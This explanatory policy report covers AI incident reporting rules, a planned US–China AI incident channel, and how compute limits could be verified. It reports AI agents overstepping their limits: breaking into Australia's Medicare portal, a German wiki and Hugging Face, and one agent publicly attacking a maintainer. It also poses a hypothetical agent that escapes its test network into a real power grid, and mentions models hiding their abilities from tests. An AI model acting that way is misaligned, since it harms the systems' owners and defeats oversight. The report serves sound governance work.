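Most incidents do not need an international response, so governments would have to agree on which ones do. Gomez and colleagues, most of them from a research programme at the British charity Arcadia Impact, propose eight questions, which an assessor would go through in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
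3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone copy a model's weights without permission, or did the developer lose control? If so, the incident goes straight to international escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
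6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Has it done permanent damage with effects in other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means nobody abroad needs to act. The researchers applied the questions to ten incidents. They escalated five, issued an alert for two and discarded three. The escalated incidents included the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

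The Medicare case happened too late to be included in the test. It involved both Australia and the United States, the harm was minor, and the same weakness had consequences elsewhere, which points to an alert. Question 3 could have taken it further, since one could say that OpenAI had lost control of its agent, but the closest of the ten cases suggests otherwise. In that case, an autonomous coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and the researchers classified this as loss of control but issued only an alert. Two governments could easily interpret the same wording differently, and one would then notify its ministers urgently while the other treated the incident as routine.

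Because it covered only ten prominent incidents, the test also gives little indication of how many trivial ones the questions would escalate internationally. The scoring involved judgement too. Gomez and colleagues escalated two cases, one about sexualised deepfakes and one about psychological harm from chatbots, because of the combined severity of many small harms, but they report that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm.

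### Why incidents go unreported

The test was more useful for finding faults in existing rules. Gomez and Machado's shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, traces several of these faults to rules that depend on information the person applying them cannot see.

A reporting rule that requires confirmed injury may depend on harm the developer cannot observe. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, the developer may see the conversation but will not see what the person does next, so it has nothing to report until people get hurt. Health authorities avoid this problem with smallpox, which countries must report to the World Health Organization from the first case.

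Rules also tend to treat incidents one at a time. At the peak of the deepfake case, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might be rated as moderate harm, but the harm from millions of them is severe. EU financial rules address this problem by requiring banks to add up computer failures that have the same cause.

Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer with a day to decide cannot work through every EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. The American laws' threshold of 50 casualties is much easier to apply, but it excludes a breach that harms 10,000 people less severely. The EU's financial rules fall between the two, with several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

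Finally, some harms are ongoing, with no distinct event to report. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reporting rule triggered by events would either never apply to this or apply every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. A rise from 0.07% to 0.08% would add about 70,000 people a week without any single conversation looking unusual. The estimate does not show that the chatbot caused these signs, which is another reason to look at changes rather than totals.

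Better data from developers would not reveal every incident. For example, a Russian influence campaign that used AI to mass-produce false news left no recognisable pattern in any developer's systems. National intelligence services, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the campaign.

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few of the reporting systems try both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need a separate system for each.

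Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm, and it works if the definitions leave little room for evasion. One study found that complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI law that covers only "loss of control" without defining it would leave companies similar room to avoid reporting.

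Voluntary reporting systems collect incidents that mandatory ones miss. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents had done no harm and fewer than 1% had done major harm. A rule that required reports only of major harm would therefore have missed almost all the incidents the hospital could learn from. The American and European AI laws have this limitation, and no binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses.

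American aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. Since 1975, pilots, controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Evidently, a good design also needs the industry's support, which the aviation regulator had sought from the start.

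Incident reporting in AI may turn out more like rail's than aviation's. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete by keeping technical details secret, that the industry has almost no labour unions to help run a reporting programme, and that AI failures are spread over many sectors. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would accept a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, so a mandate for serious incidents may now be easier to get than a voluntary system for minor ones.

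Confidential reporting matters most for employees. Many stay silent because they fear reprisals, even when a system promises anonymity, and an anonymous report is hard to investigate because investigators cannot ask the sender follow-up questions. With a confidential report, the recipient knows who sent it but tells nobody else. OpenAI's staff might have used such a channel in the summer of 2026, after the company's agents had targeted a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, which does not address the claim about executives.

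### Liability, secrecy and unreliable counts

Companies have a reason not to report incidents, because a report can be used as evidence against them. To reduce this deterrent, Australia's parliamentary committee on AI suggests barring regulators from using the contents of certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. However, the government is also considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. If a company's lawyers doubt that the protection holds in a criminal court, they will advise the company to stay silent.

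Existing law adds to the uncertainty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare breach broke no current law. But it also reports that the police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested that view.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which makes it safer for a developer to explain how a model works. But researchers, buyers and foreign regulators then learn nothing from the reports unless the state publishes a summary. As a compromise, the authority could follow NASA's practice by keeping the original report and publishing the lesson without names or technical details.

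Reports of security flaws need more careful timing. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a flaw that anyone could have used against the portal until the agency repaired it. The system's owner needs the full details of such a flaw at once, while other organisations can make do with a general warning until it is repaired. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack on it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if that exaggerates the change, a 15-day deadline is much too long for an unrepaired flaw. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would suit both needs, and the EU AI Act already allows an incomplete first report on high-risk systems.

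Public databases cannot replace official reports. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from volunteers, and the OECD's incident monitor collects news stories, so both depend heavily on what becomes public. Their totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare break-in as incident 1707. Head Topics reports three affected government websites, Reuters four and Information Age at least five, while OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. The same run of failures could therefore add one, five or more than 100 to a yearly total. To know whether AI is becoming more dangerous, a government needs a fixed unit of counting, links between related cases, and some measure of how much people use the systems, because a rise in the total may only mean that more journalists are looking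 for incidents.

### What companies tell one another

Companies can exchange warnings voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to the NIST slides, the Forum's members exchange information about exploitable flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous model abilities, for instance in hacking or biology. The Forum is not involved in mandatory reporting.

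A warning shared within a small group is likely to be useful to the other members, because they have comparable models and face many of the same attackers. The members can also agree on who may see it. The Forum argues against rules that would accidentally turn these exchanges into formal reports, or would set deadlines too short for proper analysis. Its members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them. The Medicare case also weakens the argument for allowing more time for analysis, because OpenAI spent 29 days establishing the facts and later concluded that it should have given notice without waiting for them.

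All six companies are American. The Forum does not include the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, although attackers can download their models and run them anywhere. Warnings shared only among members cannot help these developers fix the same weaknesses, and members do not learn what these developers have found. SpaceXAI is not a member either, nor are the hospitals, banks and public agencies whose systems agents break into.

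Governments receive only the incident information that companies choose to share. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI called for more transparency after the incident and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting model misbehaviour. The Forum could write such a standard for its own members, but Services Australia would still need a right to be told about incidents.

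## Emergency channels between governments

When Australia learned that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into its Medicare portal, it had little reason to suspect an American attack, because the two countries are allies and the company had admitted the break-in. If engineers in China had found the same agent in a power grid before any company came forward, their government would have had to consider whether the United States had sent it. An accident and the first stage of an attack can look the same from inside a network, since in both an intruder gets in, looks around and collects passwords.

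An emergency channel lets one government quickly question another. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls such a line "a step in the right direction". He points out that it is unclear how either country would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

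### One intrusion, with and without a channel

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can attack a simulated power grid. On a Saturday evening, the agent escapes the test network and, through rented servers in three countries, enters the control network of a real grid operator in China. The company has not noticed, but the operator's engineers can see that an intruder has reached software that could switch off substations, though it has not switched any off.

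| Stage | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Engineers disconnect what they can and alert Beijing; nobody knows whose agent it is | The same |
| First message | The foreign ministry calls the US embassy, where the weekend staff know nothing about it | A duty officer in Beijing sends a counterpart in Washington the times, the server addresses and the question "Is this yours?" |
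| Technical exchange | US officials truthfully deny an attack but cannot explain the intrusion | US officials pass the addresses to AI developers, and one company finds them in its records |
| Containment | China blocks the servers it knows about, and the agent tries others; Chinese forces may prepare to strike back | The company shuts the agent down and lists any other systems it entered |
| Follow-up | Each government keeps its own version of events | Both governments have the same record, and the operator learns how the agent got in |

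The truthful denial may make things worse. A government that had ordered the attack would deny it too, and the denial will look like a lie once Chinese investigators trace the agent to an American company.

Even with an emergency channel, the outcome depends on whether the company can recognise its own agent and answers its government on a Saturday night. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in. A company can look up a particular server address much more easily than it can search for anything suspicious, but only if it has kept the records.

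A message alone should not convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. Suppose its analysts initially consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect the Americans to call the intrusion an accident in 90% of real accidents, but also in 60% of attacks, because an attacker would want them to believe it. After such a message, the probability of an accident is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Suppose the Americans also identify the agent, stop it within an hour and list the systems it entered. If the analysts expect these steps to follow the message in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the probability rises to about 92%.

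The numbers are invented, but they show why a channel needs to carry evidence that an attacker could provide only by giving something up. An attacker that has already copied what it wanted loses little by stopping, so in that case the analysts should raise the 10% figure.

### From Woodside to Washington

President Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 for what the Los Angeles Times describes as the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The newspaper reports that Xi appeared serious about an emergency line. Officials met in Geneva the following May, and four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal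 to restrict a capability as a trap. The newspaper names only one participant in the Geneva talks, from the American side, so Chinese participants might describe them differently.

The two governments did agree on one point in Peru in November 2024, when their leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times summarises this as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the leaders' wording was narrower. An AI system could still help to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, provided that a person made the decision. Neither country gave the other a way to check that it was keeping to the agreement, but both included the point in their published accounts of the meeting.

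Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue and found it uninterested. According to the Los Angeles Times, that changed in 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York on 20 September that also covered AI. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States proposed an alert system at those talks for AI incidents that threaten national security.

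The two governments reached the agreement later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Each published its own text. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese one.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
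| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |
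| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement among the eight points |

Trump uses "super intelligence" as another word for AI, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. Taken literally, though, the American term could exclude an ordinary agent that ended up in a hospital's network, and a jointly signed text would need to rule out that reading. More seriously, neither government defined what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what notice each would give the other.

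The Chinese list also mentions a separate agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments could therefore have two lines and would need to decide which one to use if an agent got into a military system.

### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command.

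Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called on the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

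Bessent went further on the same day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering every "major military operation". A ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person would break the first commitment but probably not the second.

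Bessent is the only source for the military agreement. No written statement released after the talks mentions it, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. Bessent went on the trip and leads American relations with China, so he was well placed to know. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it was about AI in general and did not mention military decisions. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons is better documented because both governments published it.

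Even a written version would need more detail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target has little control over the decision, despite being involved in it.

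It is also unclear whether the November exchange on AI took place as planned. The Korea Times had taken the September text to refer to the leaders' own meeting. If so, their conversation in Shenzhen would count as the exchange. Bessent had predicted an exchange on testing, which would require specialists, but neither The Straits Times' report of his CNBC interview nor Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions such an exchange. These reports also do not describe a working channel, with an office at each end or a first test message. The Chinese foreign ministry announced an "action plan" for the whole relationship but gave no details or timetable, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). This evidence suggests that the channel has been promised but is not yet operating.

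### What the two governments have to settle

In comments to AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. Specialists gave VOA different answers before Shenzhen. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

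In the power grid example, Triolo's trigger would apply as soon as the engineers found the agent, while Chan's would not apply until the power went out, when Chinese leaders might already be considering retaliation. But a low threshold could produce a large number of messages, since OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents. The governments could let technical staff handle every unauthorised entry and involve politicians only when one threatens serious harm.

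Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction is useful after an investigation, but a channel has to work before anyone knows which kind of incident has occurred. She also told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo suggests having dedicated technical staff answer the channel, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. So far the main negotiators have been Bessent and He, who also handle trade. They have the standing to set up a channel, but a finance official cannot interpret server logs in an emergency. Leaving the channel with them would also make it easier for either government to suspend it during a dispute over tariffs or chips.

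Two short deadlines would work better for the channel than the 72 hours New York will give companies for ordinary incident reports. The agents broke into Hugging Face over three days in July, so under a 72-hour deadline the first report of such an attack could arrive as it was ending. The receiving office could instead acknowledge a message within an hour and send its first findings within a day. It could meet the second deadline only if domestic law required developers to report incidents and answer questions. Triolo considers such reporting rules a precondition for the channel.

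**Protecting secrets when sharing evidence.** When the country asking for help lists the servers and the route the agent took, it shows a rival where its grid operator's defences are weak and how quickly the operator notices intruders. The country that answers may have to reveal how a company tests unreleased models. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that it will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

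Cryptography can help with part of this. The operator could compute a hash of each file the agent left behind. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same file, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from it. Developers could compare these hashes with those of their own agents' files, so neither side would have to hand over the files unless there was a match. Hashing would not hide server addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type (IPv4), and a computer can hash them all within minutes.

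Politics limits the exchange more than technology does. After the September summit, Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" to China because the United States was well ahead, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. An incident channel can work within these limits, since a list of server addresses does not help anyone build a better model. Bessent expected an exchange on testing methods, but that would be harder to keep within these limits.

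### Lessons from older channels

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The two governments opened a direct line in August 1963. It carried text, which gave translators time to work and left a record, and operators tested it every hour. The governments encrypted messages with commercial Norwegian machines, so neither side had to reveal its own codes.

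The best parallel with an AI incident came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, US carriers sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going, so that Soviet forces would not mistake them for an attack. An AI channel should copy the hotline's written messages, constant testing and neutral equipment. But Johnson could explain the flight because the aircraft were under his command, while a president asked about a company's AI agent may not know it exists, so the channel has to reach developers as well as leaders.

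The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a closer model for an AI channel. It followed the Chernobyl explosion, which the Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge for more than two days, by which time Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Under the convention, a state must immediately notify, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, any country that an accident on its territory could affect. It must report the time, the place and, as far as it knows, the cause. It must also keep a contact point available at all hours. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

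The convention's list of facts to report, its permanent contact points and its rule that a likely effect abroad is enough to require notice would all suit AI well. AI accidents are harder to detect, however. Radiation revealed the Chernobyl accident, but an AI agent can leave a network before anyone notices, and investigators may mistake its traces for ordinary hacking. The convention also does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and states would probably insist on a similar exception for AI used by their military and intelligence agencies. With that exception, an American denial in the power-grid example would be weaker evidence, because it might not cover an intelligence agency's AI agent.

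The convention also covers many countries, while the planned AI channel covers two. The channel would not help Australia or the three countries whose servers the agent used in the example.

The record of US–China military lines is less encouraging. In August 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused, although the equipment was working. A common explanation is that Chinese leaders see such lines as a safety net that lets American ships and aircraft take more risks near China.

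That reasoning applies less to AI agents, because either country may find an intruder and need an answer from the other. But the episodes show that governments do not always answer a line they have installed. Staff should therefore have standing permission to acknowledge a message without waiting for a political decision. Routine use would also help. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly advises that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

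### Deception and delay

Some critics think China gains from the talks themselves. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says Xi's goal at the year's summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that American diplomacy on AI needs realistic expectations. The newspaper describes a pattern of Beijing winning concessions by saying it is behind. Chinese critics suspect the United States instead. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the economist Cui Fan says he thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

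A narrow incident channel could be worthwhile even if both suspicions are right. It does not require the United States to relax its chip controls or China to accept that it is behind. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so talking had not stopped it from acting. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he expects dialogue to help both governments understand the risks and to build some confidence. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be something to build on.

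During an incident, an attacker could also use the line to lie, calling its attack an accident and asking for time to investigate while the agent went on working. But if China later proved that the United States had lied, Chinese analysts would expect the same claim in nearly every attack. If that figure rose from 60% to 90% in the earlier calculation, China would learn nothing from the claim, because the probability of an accident would stay at 50%. The United States would then struggle to convince China after a real accident. The risk of losing credibility will not deter a government that is about to start a war and no longer cares whether the other side believes it.

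The safer protection is never to let a message delay defence. The grid operator should disconnect its substations as soon as it finds the intruder, whatever Washington says. Beijing can also decide beforehand how long to wait for an answer before considering retaliation. If the limit is one hour, a false answer or no answer can delay that decision by at most an hour.

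## Agreed limits, verification and new institutions

An emergency channel is for use after something has gone wrong. Governments could also agree in advance on what AI developers must not do and how outsiders would check. According to the United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's co-chair told the Geneva session that the world needs a common way to prove that people are putting existing AI principles into practice, and "does not need more" of them.

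### From company pledges to treaties

| | Duty | Parties | Status | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above limits the company has set | 16 companies at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.AI | Voluntary, since May 2024 | Public criticism |
| Council of Europe convention | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan | Open for signature since September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect | Questions from other parties; negotiation |
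| Red lines | Prohibit certain AI uses and behaviours everywhere | Scientists and public figures support them; no state has a duty yet | Proposal | Would depend on the treaty |
| Joint pacing | Control the speed of frontier development together | Supporters include the heads of some leading companies | Proposal; some companies have promised to admit outside evaluators | None |

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides which risks it considers intolerable, so two companies can both comply while accepting very different risks. The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and some missed that deadline without penalty. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments because it did not publish details of its safety tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after it had made the model available to the public.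 Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Governments that join must ensure that public bodies, and companies acting for them, respect human rights when they use AI. They must also address the risks from other companies, but can choose how. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and states need not apply it to national security. Each party must report to the others within two years of joining and periodically after that, but there are no inspectors or fines.

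Signing the convention does not bind a state to it. The EU signed in 2024, and the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompany a proposal for the EU to take the next step and conclude the treaty. The United States signed under President Biden but is not obliged to ratify.

Red lines would be stricter and narrower. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed five. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead people about their ability to do any of these things. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, presented a separate appeal at the General Assembly for governments to agree on red lines, with a way to enforce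 them, by the end of 2026. The Geneva Dialogue produced no such agreement, and its next session, in May 2027, falls after that deadline.

A large part of the difficulty in agreeing on red lines is wording them. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that copies its own files to a second server as a backup has broken a ban on self-replication. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, still lists "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as a research priority. Bans on particular human decisions are easier to write, because a state does not need to define self-improvement before promising never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon.

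The idea of pacing gained wider attention in 2026 through the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate the speed of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

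A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. If it leads its nearest rival by five months and pauses for three, its lead falls to two months. If it pauses for six, it ends up a month behind. If both pause for six months, the lead stays at five, provided the rival really stops. As with the safeguards that protect mainly other countries, each developer would rather leave the burden to others. An open letter in March 2023 asked every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading ones did. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, so a government would probably have to authorise the agreement.

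### One promise and how to check it

Suppose the United States and China promise that no developer on their territory will use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model unless the model has first passed agreed safety tests. The developer would have to pause training at the limit and test the partly trained model, because the finished one would not exist yet. An inspector would then need to know how much computing the developer had used, whether the tested version passed, whether the developer continued training that same version, and whether another large training run was under way elsewhere.

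A run of that size is hard to overlook. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. With 30,000 of these chips, the run would take about 96 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts. It would take fewer chips if they were newer models.

| Level of checking | What the inspector sees | What could stay hidden | What secrets it exposes | Readiness |
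|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Training logs, chip purchases, electricity bills, interviews with staff | False logs; a data centre that nobody declared | Costs, plans and the size of the company's computing fleet | Auditors can do it now |
| Model behaviour | Answers to test questions; a hash of the model file | The amount of computing; abilities that the model conceals | Test questions and the model's dangerous abilities | In use, but results can mislead |
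| Chips and computing | Where chips are and what they are working on | Chips missing from the register; training disguised as other work | Possibly the weights, training data and methods | Some location and software checks exist; proof of a whole training run is research |

An inspector can compare records that are hard to falsify together. If the logs show 5,000 chips at work but the electricity meter shows enough power for 30,000, the developer would have to explain the difference. To hide a training run, a developer could split it across ten sites with 3,000 chips each, which would look like ordinary data centres. The sites would have to exchange data throughout the training, which slows the work, although researchers have found ways to train with much less exchange. Employees might also report a hidden run if the law protected them.

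**Model behaviour.** Tests could show whether a model is dangerous, but not whether its training used 9 × 10²⁵ operations or 2 × 10²⁶. A hash of the model file ties the result to that exact file, so the developer cannot test a harmless model and continue with another. But further training changes the file, so the inspector would need a new hash at each later check and a record linking the versions. As in any safety test, the model may also hide what it can do.

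Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to detect forbidden training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how it had produced those snapshots. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check the snapshots against these records. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each of those 30,000 holds a snapshot from the run, ten random picks have a 97% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only one chip in 100 is involved, inspectors need about 300 picks for a 95% chance of finding one.

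Inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about, so they would need a register that tracks every chip from the factory. This is more realistic because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But smugglers have already got restricted chips past American export controls, so the register would start with gaps. China is also expanding its own chip production, and a register run by foreigners would have to cover those factories too.

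Verification conflicts most deeply with secrecy. To prove that a training record is genuine, a developer may have to let someone repeat part of the training, which requires the weights, the data and the method. A shared computer inside the developer's building could repeat that part and report to the inspector only whether the result matched the record. Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement of what software they are running, but researchers with physical access to such hardware have defeated protections of this kind, and a state that hosts a data centre always has that access.

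An inspector would also have to decide which training counts toward the limit. If the agreement counted only the first stage, a developer could stay under the limit by stopping at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then training the model further on the outputs of a larger one. The World Internet Conference proposes coordinating verification so that outsiders can check safety commitments, compare them and follow them over time. This coordination would be most useful at first for definitions and records, which inspectors could start working on before the chip methods are ready.

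### Three kinds of institution

| | Standards body | Inspectorate | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest existing model | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| What goes in | Test methods and national experience | States' declarations, records and access to sites | Money, computing power and researchers |
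| What happens | Governments agree on rules, and auditors check how each state supervises its own companies | Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find | Scientists from several countries work on shared problems |
| What comes out | Standards and reports on national oversight | A finding that a state has complied or not | Research and tools, possibly models |
| Where it breaks | States adopt the rules and enforce them badly | States hide sites or block penalties | Members disagree over who controls the results; outsiders carry on as before |

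The International Civil Aviation Organization cannot fine a country, but other countries can refuse flights by airlines from a state with poor oversight. Under a similar system for AI, countries could close their markets to models from states that failed an audit. This would do little about open-weight models, which people can download from abroad without going through a seller.

The comparison with the IAEA, which began work in 1957, is popular because few producers can make AI chips or enriched uranium, so a large stock of either is hard to build up unnoticed. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and report discrepancies to a board of governments, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared activities. States can now sign a protocol, approved in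 1997, that gives the agency wider access. An AI inspectorate would need similarly wide access from the start, because an undeclared data centre is the most obvious way to cheat.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards stops holding once training is over. A finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy, whereas uranium sealed by inspectors has to be physically moved. Enforcement would also be weak, because the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can both veto penalties in the Security Council. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Geneva session that the usual multilateral model dates from the 1950s and that AI needs a new approach.

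A joint laboratory would be easier for rivals to accept if it did only research whose results neither minded the other having, such as work on the verification methods above. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that such a project can include the United States, China, Russia and the EU, but also that it can be slow. Its members signed their agreement in 2006, and research operations are now expected to begin in 2034. A laboratory that trained frontier models would face a harder problem, because any member with a copy of the weights could leave and use them.

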